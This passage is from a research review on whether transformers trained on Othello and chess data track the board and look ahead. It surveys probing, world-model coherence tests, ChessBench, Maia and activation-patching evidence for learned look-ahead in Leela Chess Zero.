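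Whether a network tracks the board with local rules or a general routine matters for planning, because a planner has to work out what the board would look like after moves that nobody has made. A general routine for updating the board could be applied to imagined moves, but a local rule that responds to the latest move in the transcript may be of no use for them.

### Testing whether the boards are coherent

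*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses a simple game to show that making legal moves is weak evidence that a network has an accurate model of the world. Players take turns dropping discs into seven columns, and a move is illegal only when the column is full. If the board has 1,000 rows, a program that picks columns at random makes legal moves in more than 99% of positions, even though it keeps no record of the board.

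Vafa and colleagues therefore test longer continuations. Their compression test takes two move lists that lead to the same position and checks whether the network allows the same continuations after both. Their distinction test takes two different positions and checks whether the network can tell which continuations are legal in one but not the other. They applied both to the original Othello networks:

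| Training games | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Championship | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Synthetic | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The synthetic version, which supplied most of the evidence for an internal board, scores close to a perfect 1 on each measure. The championship version fails on these measures and also when play departs from its predictions. When Vafa and colleagues replaced 10% of each version's moves with random legal ones, the championship version completed only 5% of games without an illegal move, compared with 97% for the synthetic version.

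Vafa and colleagues found the same contrast in networks trained on routes between intersections in Manhattan. A network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route for 97% of new pairs of intersections, which looks like planning, but its compression score was only 0.10. When they forced it to take the legal turn it ranked lowest 10% of the time, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 6%. A network trained on random walks still produced valid routes almost every time under the same detours. Networks may learn less about the surrounding world from purposeful examples because those examples rarely stray from good routes. However, the random-walk network was also larger and, like the synthetic Othello network, had far more training data.

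A network that passes these tests may still not use the board for anything else. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) gave Othello positions random labels of 0 or 1, fine-tuned networks on small samples, and checked whether the networks gave the same label to move lists that led to the same board. A transformer pretrained on Othello scored 0.703, no better than the 0.708 of one without pretraining. The pretrained networks tended to group different boards that had the same legal moves. A network fine-tuned to output the board often produced one with some wrong squares but the correct set of legal moves. Vafa and colleagues conclude that such a network recovers "enough of" the board for its original task.

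*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2026) describes a search for legal chess games that would lead a network into an illegal move. None of the 24 networks tested was reliable, even though those trained on the largest datasets made legal moves at least 99.75% of the time on ordinary test games. The strongest opponent chose whichever legal move made an illegal reply most likely. It led a network trained on 16 million Lichess games into an illegal move in just under 40% of attempts when play started from familiar openings, and in 86% after 60 random moves.

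Balogh and Jelasity also argue that the boards recovered by probes mostly play no causal role in these networks. They tested the Lichess network against an opponent that tried to confuse its board probe. When this opponent did force an illegal move, the move was usually illegal on the probe's board too, so the network contained the information needed to reject the move but played it anyway.

This seems to contradict Karvonen's editing results, but Balogh and Jelasity probed only the last layer. In Othello, Hazineh and colleagues found that the board can still be read from the last layer, even though editing it there no longer has any effect. Karvonen's edits included earlier layers and produced large, specific changes in the network's moves. Both results could hold if a chess network uses its board in earlier layers, but not reliably enough to prevent every illegal move.

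### Tracking a position and planning from it

The editing experiments give good evidence that networks trained only on transcripts can represent the current position and use it to choose a move. Planning would also require look-ahead, which none of these experiments found.

Planning ahead would not have helped the network predict moves in the synthetic Othello games, because the moves were random and it only needed to know which ones were legal. Players in the championship games, however, chose moves for their consequences. Li and colleagues found that when the network was trained on these games, its predictions depended on many more squares than the ones that made a move legal, which is consistent with some knowledge of strategy. But all these squares were on the current board, and a heuristic could weigh them without representing any later position.

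Yuan and Søgaard tried to test longer-term planning by asking their models for two moves in a row. With the full synthetic dataset, error rates rose from under 0.1% for one move to between 2.8% and 6.2% for two. But a model can make a legal second move just by updating the board after the first, so the test does not show whether it chose the first move with the second in mind.

Of these networks, Karvonen's are the most likely to have learned look-ahead, because human chess players calculate ahead and a network that did the same could predict their moves better. But Karvonen trained the board probes on current positions, and the edits removed pieces from the current board, so neither the probes nor the edits tested for look-ahead.

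These networks may also have few layers left for look-ahead in the same forward pass if it requires an accurate representation of the board. Karvonen's probes reached their best accuracy only at layer 6 of the 8-layer network, and the 16-layer network needed 12 layers to reach a similar level. Chess networks that receive the board as input don't have this problem.

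## Chess transformers trained on engine evaluations and human moves

Ruoss and colleagues gave their transformers the board directly, to see how closely supervised training could approximate the results of Stockfish's search. Their dataset, ChessBench, holds about 530 million positions. Stockfish 16 estimated the chance of winning from each position and after each legal move, producing 15.3 billion move evaluations. Running these one after another would take about 24 years.

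Stockfish scores positions in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. Ruoss and colleagues converted a score c into a win percentage:

win % = 100 / (1 + e^(−0.00368c))

An advantage of one pawn (c = 100) comes to about 59%.

### Three training targets

The action-value networks take a position s and a legal move a, and learn to predict Q(s, a), the win percentage Stockfish assigns to that move. A program runs the network once for each legal move and plays the one with the highest prediction. The state-value networks learn to predict V(s), the win percentage Stockfish assigns to a position. The program runs the network on the position that each legal move would produce, and plays the move that gives the opponent the lowest predicted win percentage. The behaviour-cloning networks learn to predict which move Stockfish rated highest. They output a probability for every move in a single run, and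 the program plays the most probable one.

The three main networks all learned action values. Ruoss and colleagues rated them in a tournament against other engines and tested them on 10,000 Lichess puzzles, counting a puzzle as solved only if every move was right.

| Player | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Network, 9 million parameters | 2025 | 88.9% |
| Network, 136 million parameters | 2259 | 94.5% |
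| Network, 270 million parameters | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Stockfish 16, 50 ms per legal move | 2711 | 99.8% |
| Stockfish 16, 1.5 s per position | 2935 | 100% |

Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in the training data, so the networks must generalise. But the largest one finished 412 Elo points behind the version of Stockfish that had labelled its data, and a player that far behind would be expected to score about 9% of the available points. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) have since narrowed the gap in *Chessformer* with a 191-million-parameter transformer that learned from Leela's search-assisted games. It reached 2466 on a scale tied to Ruoss and colleagues' ratings and solved 97.2% of the puzzles.

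In blitz games against people on Lichess, the 270-million-parameter network earned a rating of 2895, which Ruoss and colleagues call grandmaster level. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, avoid the word "grandmaster" for such networks because ratings depend on the pool of opponents and nobody has tested the networks at classical time controls. Against Lichess bots, the network's rating was 2299. Chess masters who reviewed the games for Ruoss and colleagues traced most losses against bots to a single tactical blunder, which looking a few moves ahead should prevent.

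### Amortized planning

Ruoss and colleagues call their approach amortized planning. Stockfish calculates once, while labelling the data, and the network learns to predict the results with little computation, whereas an engine that searches has to calculate afresh at every move.

Suppose a knight sacrifice forces checkmate in four moves. Stockfish finds the mate by exploring moves and replies, then gives the sacrifice a 100% win probability. The network only has to learn to output 100% for that position and move. The label contains none of the moves Stockfish examined, and the network could produce the same output through look-ahead or a heuristic.

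The labels can also make a network look as if it has no plan. Ruoss and colleagues labelled every forced mate as a 100% chance of winning, however many moves it took. In one game, their smallest network could have forced mate in three but chose a line that took five. The network has no record of its earlier moves, so it can begin one winning line, switch to another and end up with a draw. To prevent this in games against people and bots, Ruoss and colleagues let Stockfish choose among the top five moves when all five scored above 99%, so those games involved a little search. A network that calculated the mate in three and the mate in five perfectly would also have learned to score them equally, so the indecision isn't evidence against look-ahead.

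As in the path-finding networks, any internal search would probably need many layers. Ruoss and colleagues varied the number of layers while keeping the number of parameters fixed. Puzzle accuracy was 54.7% with two layers, 40.5% with four, 79.5% with eight and 81.3% with 16. Using 32 layers gave no further gain. But more layers can also support better heuristics, so this result doesn't show that the networks search.

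### Copying values and copying moves

Ruoss and colleagues compared the three targets by training small networks on labels from 1 million games. In a second comparison, they gave each network 40 million labels. The Elo figures are relative to behaviour cloning.

| Target | Puzzles solved | Elo, same games | Elo, same number of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action values | 83.3% | +492 | +252 |
| State values | 77.5% | +257 | +264 |
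| Behaviour cloning | 65.7% | 0 | 0 |

Much of the advantage of training on action values came from having about 30 times as many labels, one for each legal move. But even with the same number of labels, behaviour cloning did much worse than training on action values or state values. Ruoss and colleagues attribute this mainly to its labels containing less information. Each label identifies the best move, but doesn't show whether the next best was nearly as good or lost immediately. They suspect that training on the engine's full distribution of preferences over moves would close most of the gap.

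Monroe and colleagues' results fit that suspicion. Their network learned the whole distribution of moves that Leela's search had explored, and reached a rating of 2374 when it played its most probable move. Choosing moves by value instead raised the rating to 2466. This difference is much smaller than in Ruoss and colleagues' experiment, but the two experiments also used different architectures and data.

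The targets also differ in how much computation happens outside the network. In *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, Monroe and Chalmers (2024) point out that choosing a move by comparing values emulates a search one move deep. A state-value network doesn't need to compute how a move changes the board, because the program makes the move before the network evaluates the position, whereas a behaviour-cloning network must choose from the current position alone. Finding a hard move is therefore better evidence of internal look-ahead in a behaviour-cloning network than in a state-value network, even though behaviour cloning produces weaker players overall.

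Copying an engine that searches is also different from learning to play well without search. Miłosz and colleagues describe the engine's move rankings as only a noisy guide to the best move for a player that can't search. For instance, a sacrifice that wins only with perfect follow-up may be a bad choice for a network that will miss the follow-up. The network's weaker play also leads to positions that are rare in the engine's games.

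### Unfamiliar positions and variants

A network that relies on stored judgement should play worse as positions become less like its training data, while a general procedure for looking ahead should still work as long as the rules stay the same. In Fischer random chess, also called Chess960, the pieces behind the pawns are shuffled at the start. Ruoss and colleagues' smallest network was rated 2054 in ordinary chess on Lichess but only 1539 in this variant.

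Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) tested this more thoroughly in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*. They trained a 270-million-parameter network to clone Stockfish's moves from ChessBench, after removing every position in which a player had two bishops on squares of the same colour or more pieces of one type than at the start of a game, such as three queens. They then tested the network on positions like these and on stranger ones, allowing it to make illegal moves.

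| Positions | Legal moves | Agreement with Stockfish's first choice |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test positions | 100% | 56.3% |
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% |
| Puzzles with extra pieces or same-colour bishops | 99.6% | 67.7% |
| Other positions with extra pieces | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Other positions with same-colour bishops | 97.6% | 30.6% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| Up to 15 knights and 4 rooks against a lone king | 90.2% | 2.0% |

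The network's ability to follow the rules carried over almost everywhere. In the unfamiliar puzzles, it made only four illegal moves, each with a pinned piece that was shielding its own king from attack. Its ability to find tactics in puzzles carried over nearly as well.

Agreement with Stockfish's top move was much lower in the other unfamiliar positions, partly because a puzzle usually has one good move while a starting position has several. With a dozen extra knights, White probably has many winning moves, so agreement with Stockfish is a poor measure of move quality.

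Full games are a better test of strategy. Mészáros and colleagues entered the network in tournaments against five weakened versions of Stockfish. It came third of six in standard chess and fifth in Chess960, which shuffles the pieces' starting positions. The Chess960 games began only after Stockfish had played ten moves for each side, so unfamiliar openings can't fully explain the lower placing. Against opponents on Lichess, the network's ratings in the two games were almost the same (1550 and 1571). Mészáros and colleagues suggest that the shuffle hurts people too, because they also rely on familiar patterns and openings, while Stockfish searches the same way in both games.

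This suggests that the network depends heavily on stored judgement, but it doesn't rule out look-ahead. A network could calculate several moves correctly and then misjudge the unfamiliar position at the end of the line.

The network came last in Horde, a variant in which White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all of them. The input did not indicate that Black's goal had changed, so even a capable planner would have pursued an impossible checkmate. However, the network won more games as Black (76 of 250) than as White (31 of 250), whose goal was still checkmate.

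### Maia and the limits of copying people

Human moves are less consistent than an engine's, and many are mistakes. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) introduced Maia, a set of nine networks that predict human moves without search. Each network was trained on 12 million Lichess games between players in one rating band, with bands ranging from 1100 to 1900. The best network predicted about 53% of moves correctly, and each was most accurate for players close to its band. *Maia-2* (2024) replaced the set with one network, trained on 169 million games, that takes the players' ratings as an input. Its successor Maia-3, from Monroe and colleagues, predicts 57.1% of moves correctly on a different test set.

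McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that adding search to Maia lowered its accuracy in predicting human moves by 5 to 10 percentage points, even though people calculate ahead when they play. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, improved accuracy by keeping the search close to Maia's own move probabilities. The gain was 0.2 points for players rated around 1100, 0.5 points at 1500 and 1.1 points at 1900. They take this as consistent with stronger players planning more deeply. It also suggests that Maia alone doesn't reproduce all of that planning.

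Maia's playing strength shows a similar pattern. According to *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022), the network trained on games by 1100-rated players had a Lichess blitz rating of 1487. But Jacob and colleagues report that the network trained on players rated 1900 to 1999 was hundreds of points weaker than those players. It played as well as they did only in bullet games, which leave almost no time to calculate.

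### How a copy can outplay its teachers

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) studied how a network can become stronger than every player in its training data. They trained 50-million-parameter transformers on move lists from Lichess games, capping the players' ratings at a different level for each network. The networks trained with caps of 1000 and 1300 both played at about 1500, but the one trained with a cap of 1500 did not exceed it.

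Their explanation is that the network averages its teachers. If k players contribute equally to the data, a perfectly trained network learns the average of their move probabilities:

f̄(y | x) = (1/k) Σ fᵢ(y | x)

Here fᵢ(y | x) is the probability that player i makes move y in position x. If the network picks moves at random in these proportions, its expected result is the average of the players' results, so it can't beat the best of them. It can beat all of them if it always picks the most probable move, or nearly always does so by sampling at a low "temperature", a setting that concentrates probability on the most likely moves.

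For example, suppose each player finds the best move 40% of the time and otherwise makes one of six different mistakes, each 10% of the time. The network learns to assign a probability of 0.4 to the best move and 0.1 to each mistake. If it always plays the most probable move, it finds the best move every time, which none of the players do. This amounts to a majority vote and requires no representation of what happens after the move.

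The experiments support this account. The networks exceeded their rating caps only at low temperature. For the network capped at 1000, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the estimated chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move, with much larger gains in a few positions. We would expect this pattern if the vote mostly removes occasional blunders. Zhang and colleagues also found less variety in the moves of the group capped at 1500, which may explain why that network gained nothing. They attribute their results to the removal of errors, not to new abstract reasoning.

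Averaging players' choices, as in a majority vote, can remove mistakes that they make in different ways, but not a mistake that most of them share, such as overlooking a deep combination. It also can't supply a calculation that the network can't reproduce. That would explain why Maia's weakest network plays better than the players it was trained on, while its strongest plays worse than the players it was trained on. But averaging explains only the advantage over those players, not how the network predicts their moves. Most middlegame positions are new to the network, so it needs some way to predict moves in them, which could involve heuristics, look-ahead or both.

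### What playing strength can show

A high rating rules out simple memorisation but, like a single good move, doesn't reveal the method behind it.

A chess network's rating is an unreliable guide to its tactical skill. Miłosz and colleagues further trained a strong Leela network that had learned by imitation, using several methods. The version they trained only on puzzles improved most at tactics but lost about 260 Elo points in play.

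Like Karvonen's network, Maia-2 can be more capable than its moves suggest. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) studied positions in which it blunders when set to a low rating but finds the best move at higher settings. Probes for 172 chess concepts, such as threats to particular pieces, were about 96% accurate at every setting. Retraining only the final layer raised the share of best moves in the lowest rating band from 14.4% to 82.8%. Some of the improvement may come from new learning, since the retraining used the correct moves as labels. But the earlier layers didn't change, so they must already have held most of the information needed. The concepts describe the current board, so this hidden ability doesn't have to involve look-ahead.

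More targeted behavioural tests could reveal more about how a network chooses its moves. One such test varies how far ahead the decisive event lies, as Miłosz and colleagues did with puzzles that require mate in a given number of moves. Their original network solved 77% of the mates in four. The first move is the best test of look-ahead, because each later position is a new input and closer to the mate. A sharp drop in accuracy beyond a certain distance would suggest a procedure with a limited number of steps, whereas heuristics would probably get worse more gradually.

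Another option is to change a detail that matters only because of what happens later. Monroe and Chalmers give an example in which Black can trap a white rook by pushing a pawn to b4, as long as White's own pawn on b2 blocks the rook's retreat. Their network gave the push a probability of 37%, which fell to under 5% without the b2 pawn. Look-ahead would produce that change, but so would a heuristic for trapped rooks that checks the square behind them. A convincing test would need many such pairs of unfamiliar positions, with the consequence several moves away. A more complex heuristic might still pass, so the case for look-ahead in chess rests mainly on evidence from inside a network, which Jenner and colleagues looked for in Leela.

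## Look-ahead in the policy network of Leela Chess Zero

Jenner and colleagues found that in difficult tactical positions, Leela's policy network represents the move its player will make next turn and depends on that representation when it chooses the current move. This is the most direct evidence of look-ahead in any chess network. But Leela learned by copying a program that searches, and the evidence comes from a small, carefully selected set of positions.

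### What the network copied

The full Leela engine combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search, which gradually builds a tree of possible continuations. The network's policy output guides which moves the search explores, and its value output estimates the chances of a win, draw or loss in each position the search reaches. The search visits moves that look promising more often, and the engine plays the most visited move.

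The visit counts also serve as the policy's training target. If the search visits move a N(a) times, the target probability for that move is

π(a) = N(a) / Σ N(b)

where the sum runs over all legal moves b. If 540 of 600 visits go to a knight sacrifice, the network learns to give the sacrifice a probability of 0.9. The target doesn't include any of the replies and follow-ups that the search examined. If the network represents them, it didn't learn to do so by copying them from a label.

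Leela Chess Zero's *What are networks and runs?* describes two ways of training Leela's networks. The official runs, which can take half a year, use reinforcement learning, in which a network plays against itself with the help of search, learns from the games, and then generates better ones. Contributors then train other networks on the stored games, which takes a few weeks and usually produces stronger play. Jenner and colleagues' network, from the T82 series, learned by supervised training on search results from an earlier model. Monroe and Chalmers, who helped develop Leela's transformers, trained a later network in a similar way and saw no loss of quality from using a fixed set of games.

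The two kinds of training overlap, since even in the official runs the policy output learns by imitating the search. The result of the game trains the value output, which then guides later searches. T82 fits the definition of imitation training because its own moves did not affect the games it learned from, but its teacher's strength came from both reinforcement learning and search.

Learning from its own games may still improve a network beyond what imitation achieves. Leela Chess Zero's *How well do Lc0 networks compare to the greatest transformer network* (2024) compares T2 and T80, two networks with the same architecture, and attributes T80's considerably better results on the hardest puzzles to reinforcement learning.

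T82 has 15 layers, 24 attention heads per layer and 109 million parameters. It normally receives the last eight board positions, but Jenner and colleagues fine-tuned it to use only the current one, which didn't weaken its play. It scores each move using only the final vectors of the squares where the piece starts and lands. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network might also store information about future moves on the squares involved, so they looked for it there.

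### Selecting puzzles that heuristics can't easily solve

Jenner and colleagues count each player's turn as a separate move. In their knight-sacrifice puzzle, the knight's move to g6 is the 1st, Black's capture is the 2nd, and the rook's checkmate on h4 is the 3rd.

Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move and a recorded best line of at least three moves. Many of the solutions look natural, so a network could find them with a heuristic. To remove these puzzles, they dropped any in which a much weaker Leela network, with only 390,000 parameters, gave more than 10% probability to any of the winning player's moves.

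They also required the full network to give at least 50% to each of those moves, since there is no reason to expect a network to represent a winning line it can't find. Finally, the weak network had to give at least 50% to the opponent's reply. If Black had two good replies, White's next move might depend on which one Black chose, and there would be no single future move to look for. About 22,500 puzzles remained, or 2.5% of the original set.

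This selection makes look-ahead easier to detect, but the results therefore don't show how often the network uses it. In the discussion of Jenner and colleagues' online summary, Jenner adds that the mechanisms seemed much less common in random positions.

### Patching the square of a future move

To find an altered position for each puzzle, Jenner and colleagues used a program to try adding or removing a pawn and moving other pieces. It kept changes that lowered the full network's probability for the winning move to less than 10% but hardly affected the weak network's rating of that move. For example, adding an enemy pawn that attacks the winning move's target square would often be a poor choice, because even a simple heuristic would detect the threat. A subtler change might instead prevent the checkmate two moves later.

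They then patched activations from the altered position into the run on the original, one square and one layer at a time, and measured the effect on the log odds of the winning move:

log odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

Here p is the move's probability. At 50% the odds are 1 to 1 and the log odds are 0. A fall of 1.88 in log odds divides the odds by e^1.88, or about 6.6, whatever the starting probability. Log odds therefore put changes to confident and less confident choices on the same scale.

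| Fall in log odds | Odds divided by | New probability if it was 50% | New probability if it was 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 1.7 | 37% | 84% |
| 1.5 | 4.5 | 18% | 67% |
| 1.88 | 6.6 | 13% | 58% |

In the example, the altered position differs from the original on h6. In the early layers, patching h6 has the largest effect because the two runs hardly differ on other squares yet. In the middle layers, the largest effect comes from patching h4, where the rook will give checkmate. In the late layers, it comes from patching g6, from which the network computes the knight move's score. The information that decides the knight's move therefore seems to pass through the square of the later rook move.

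The same sequence appears in the averages. In layer 10, patching the 3rd move's target square lowered the log odds of the winning move by an average of 1.88. Jenner and colleagues compared this with the most influential of the other squares in each puzzle, leaving out the altered square and the 1st move's target. Patching those squares lowered the log odds by an average of 0.55. The comparison is demanding because the most influential of 61 squares is picked separately for every puzzle, while the solution fixes the 3rd move's target in advance.

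The effect varies a lot between puzzles, which the averages don't show. In the interview *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead* (Filan, 2024), Jenner said that some of the selected puzzles showed no effect, while in others a small intervention cut the winning move's probability from 50 or 60% to about 10%. Jenner guesses that look-ahead always runs to some extent but often makes no difference, because heuristics have already found the move.

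### Attention heads that connect the moves

If information about the rook on h4 influences the knight move, some part of the network has to carry it from h4 to g6. Jenner and colleagues patched the output of each attention head in turn, and patching L12H12, a head in the 12th layer, had by far the largest average effect.

An attention head in this network has 64 × 64 = 4,096 attention weights, one for each pair of squares. In 29.8% of the puzzles, the largest weight in L12H12 was the one that carries information from the 3rd move's target to the 1st move's target. Setting this one weight to zero lowered the log odds of the winning move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect. The network computes about 1.5 million attention weights, so changing only one is an unusually precise intervention. But in most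 of the puzzles, changing this weight had a smaller effect, so L12H12 can only be one of several routes.

The network must also work out what the future move would achieve. Jenner and colleagues found 78 heads whose attention follows the way one type of piece moves: 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. If a rook will land on h4, the rook heads could identify the squares it would attack from there.

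To test this, they stopped the heads for the relevant piece from carrying information out of the 3rd move's target square. They left the connection to the piece's starting square intact, so the network could still represent the move but not its consequences. They used only puzzles in which the winning line continued after the 3rd move. In 60% of these puzzles, the log odds of the best move fell by at least 1.5. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or blocking the same heads at a random square, had little effect.

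These heads aren't specialised for look-ahead, though. The squares a rook can reach also matter in the current position, and the input helps by listing, for each square, the squares that some piece could reach from it in one move. In Monroe and Chalmers' later network, similar heads keep their pattern even when the piece they follow is no longer on the board. They can also make mistakes. Leela Chess Zero's *Transformer Progress* (2024) describes a head in another Leela network that marks which enemy pieces can move to a given square. In one position it marked a knight on d4 as able to reach f6, which it can't. The Leela team suspects that the head only checks whether a piece of a suitable type is a knight's, bishop's or rook's move away. If so, even a network with look-ahead may use heuristics to predict what a future move would do.

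### Reading the future move

The patching experiments show that the 3rd move's square is important, but not that the network represents the move itself. Jenner and colleagues therefore trained a probe to identify where the 3rd move would land, using the same kind of calculation that L12H12 uses to set its attention. The probability it gives to square y is

Pr(y) = softmax(h_yᵀ UᵀV h_g + c)

where h_y is the network's vector at square y, h_g is its vector at the 1st move's target square, and U, V and c are learned. The softmax function turns the 64 scores into probabilities that add up to 1. On puzzles outside its training data, the probe was right 92% of the time after layer 12. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a network with random weights.

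A random network is a weak baseline, because a trained network computes many facts about the current board from which a probe might guess a future move. The choice of puzzles partly answers this objection. The weak network gave the correct 3rd move no more than 10% probability even when it received the board after Black's reply, so simple chess patterns would rarely have been enough to guess that move. But the full network could still compute facts that allow a probe to guess the move without using them to represent a future move.

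A successful intervention based on the probe would strengthen the case for look-ahead. Jenner told Filan that removing the direction found by the probe often hurt the network's play, but so did other changes of similar size. The team also had no result in which adding a direction made the network prepare for a different future move. The argument for look-ahead therefore depends on combining the probe, which shows that information about the 3rd move is present, with the separate experiments on squares and attention heads, which show that the network uses information stored in the same place.

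Much of this evidence comes from puzzles with sacrifices. In 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% of the original set, the 1st and 2nd moves land on the same square, usually because the opponent captures a sacrificed piece. Jenner and colleagues found weaker effects in the remaining 17%. In those puzzles, the single weight in L12H12 mattered less than the head's other weights combined, so the head may do something else there. The square of the opponent's reply was never especially important, perhaps because the selected replies were obvious.

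### Look-ahead or multi-move patterns

A critic responding to Jenner and colleagues' online summary argued that none of this rules out pattern recognition. On this account, the network first learns that a knight move to g6 is often good when the enemy king is on h8, another piece covers g8, and a rook can reach the h-file. It then learns exceptions, such as when a black bishop on d2 can drop back to h6 to block the check, or when a black knight on g2 guards h4. A network with enough of these patterns would also store important information on h4 and carry it to g6, so disrupting that information would spoil its choice, as Jenner and colleagues observed.

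The two accounts differ in how far the method generalises. Suppose a network has seen bishops block checks, but never in this combination. If it follows the line move by move, it can find that the bishop stops the mate. A network that relies on a stored pattern can't, because no training example included this exception.

Jenner replied that there is a continuous range between the two. A network might learn the pattern for one set of squares, for all rook checkmates along the h-file, or for every checkmate that a piece can block. Jenner places Leela somewhere in the middle, mainly because the same attention heads take part in many positions.

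The disagreement is partly about what counts as look-ahead. A network that recognizes a pattern including "the rook must be able to reach h4 next move" represents a future move and uses it to choose the present one. That satisfies the definition of look-ahead, even if the network can do it only for familiar kinds of combination. The critic reserves the term for a general procedure that would also work on unfamiliar combinations, and the experiments don't show that Leela has such a procedure.

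In September 2024 the critic tested the idea on chess problems by human composers, which are often stranger than positions from real games. Of the 1,895 problems, each with only one winning move, 1,274 were forced mates in fewer than ten moves. Leela chose the right first move in slightly more than half. It solved longer mates more often than shorter ones, although longer mates should have been harder if it was calculating them. Calculation should also have led it to predict a win when it chose correctly, but its predicted chance of winning averaged about 40% on the mates it solved, whatever their length, and about 30% on those it missed. When White was far behind in material, the average fell to about zero even in problems Leela had solved.

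These results suggest that Leela often finds the right first move without calculating the win. They provide less evidence about positions in which its look-ahead works. The critic noted that shorter mates probably have more surprising first moves, because the composer has fewer later moves to make surprising. That could explain why the shorter mates were harder. Jenner argued that the problems were too difficult for Leela, which may have chosen many first moves because they looked natural. Jenner and colleagues had tried to exclude such cases by removing every puzzle whose first move the weak network could find.

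By the end of their discussion, Jenner and the critic were close to agreement. The critic accepted that Leela might combine pattern recognition with occasional look-ahead, and Jenner thought it plausible that look-ahead accounts for only a small part of Leela's strength.

The critic also suggested a more decisive experiment. A network would learn both to choose moves and to predict forced mates, but the training data for the second task would leave out one type of combination. The network should still recognise those mates if it could follow its own predicted moves to the final position, but should fail if it relied on stored patterns. Jenner expected a network to pass if the missing type was narrow, but was less sure if it was broad. Jenner also noted that the two tasks might share so much computation that success would be easy to explain.

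### Longer lines and alternative moves

Cruz (2025) studied the same network in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* and found signs that it represents moves further ahead. The count again includes both players' turns, so the 7th move is the player's fourth, counting the current one.

Cruz first sorted the puzzles by where the moves land, numbering the target squares in order of first appearance. Jenner and colleagues' example is a 112 puzzle, because the knight and the pawn that captures it both land on g6 and the rook lands on a new square. In a 123 puzzle, all three moves land on different squares. Sorting the puzzles this way makes it possible to check whether one average hides several mechanisms.

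L12H12 was the most important head in type 112 puzzles, but no single head had a strong effect in type 122 or 123 puzzles. Among type 112 puzzles, L12H12 was more important when the line ended in checkmate, while L12H17, in the same layer, was more important in longer lines that did not end in checkmate. The explanation that one head carries information back from the future move therefore applies mainly to sacrifices that lead to checkmate.

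Within those limits, the network seems to reuse the same mechanisms for moves at different distances ahead. Patching the 5th move's target had a strong effect in 11223 puzzles, where the player makes two sacrifices in a row, a moderate effect in 11234 puzzles, and a barely visible effect in 11233 puzzles. Cruz found the same order for the 3rd move, with the strongest effect when the two moves before it share a square and the weakest when it lands where the opponent has just moved. This is some evidence against a separate memorised pattern for every combination, since a mechanism that responds to the relation between successive moves can apply to many combinations.

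The evidence is weaker for moves further ahead. Probe accuracy fell with each successive move and was low for the 7th, though still higher than on a random network. Cruz had only 2,200 puzzles of that length and suggests that the 7th move is near the network's limit. The probes also detected information about the opponent's moves, but patching the squares of those moves had no clear effect. If the network does follow a line of play, it doesn't seem to store the opponent's moves in the same way as those of the side it is playing.

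Cruz also looked for search, which requires considering more than one line. The test used 609 puzzles with two good lines, A and B, whose first moves each had a probability of about 50%. When Cruz patched the square of B's 3rd move, the network often became more likely to play A's 1st move. Likewise, patching the square of A's 3rd move often made B's 1st move more likely. Information about a later move in one line can therefore shift the network's choice to the other line.

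This comes close to showing search, because the network represents two continuations and making one look worse changes its choice. However, the move probabilities must add up to 1, so anything that lowers the score of B's first move raises the probability of A's. The network may evaluate each line separately, perhaps by matching it to a known pattern, and compare them only at the output. Consistent with this, L12H12 carried information within each line but not between the two lines. Cruz says the experiments can't settle whether the network plans or uses sophisticated pattern matching.

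An unpublished test that Jenner described to Filan also suggests look-ahead. In a few hand-made puzzles, White could begin a checkmating sequence with either of two moves. When the team disrupted the network's information about one move, the network still predicted a win. When they disrupted both, its win prediction dropped sharply. The network seems to have represented that either move would be enough, as a search would. The team did not find a way to repeat the test on many puzzles.

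### Correct moves that later layers override

Cruz noticed that L12H12 could carry information back from the 3rd move of the winning line even in puzzles where Leela then preferred another move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) studied such failures systematically.

The logit lens shows which move a network would choose if it stopped at an earlier layer. It leaves out everything the later layers add to the residual stream and passes what remains to the policy output as usual. In a tournament between versions of Leela shortened this way, the rating rose unevenly, from 993 after layer 5 (counting from 0) to only 1117 after layer 11, and then to 1670 after layer 13. The complete network reached 2268.

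In many puzzles, an intermediate layer ranked the winning move first but the complete network played something else. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles. Using nearly the same selection rules as Jenner and colleagues, they collected 8,648 of them, compared with 23,601 puzzles that the network solved. They also required the complete network to find all the player's remaining moves when given the correct first move. About 46% of the forgotten puzzles ended in checkmate, and roughly half of those were mates in two.

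An intermediate layer might have ranked the winning move first by luck. The early layers favour captures and the middle ones favour checks, and the solution involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, so a layer that simply favoured checks would sometimes rank the right sacrifice first. Sandmann and colleagues therefore repeated Jenner and colleagues' experiments on the forgotten puzzles.

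The network still showed signs of look-ahead in the forgotten puzzles. The target square of the 3rd move in the winning line was again unusually important, though the effects were somewhat smaller than in solved puzzles. A probe identified the 3rd move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. In 61.6% of these puzzles, removing the weight in L12H12 that links the 3rd move to the 1st had a larger effect than removing the head's other 4,095 weights.

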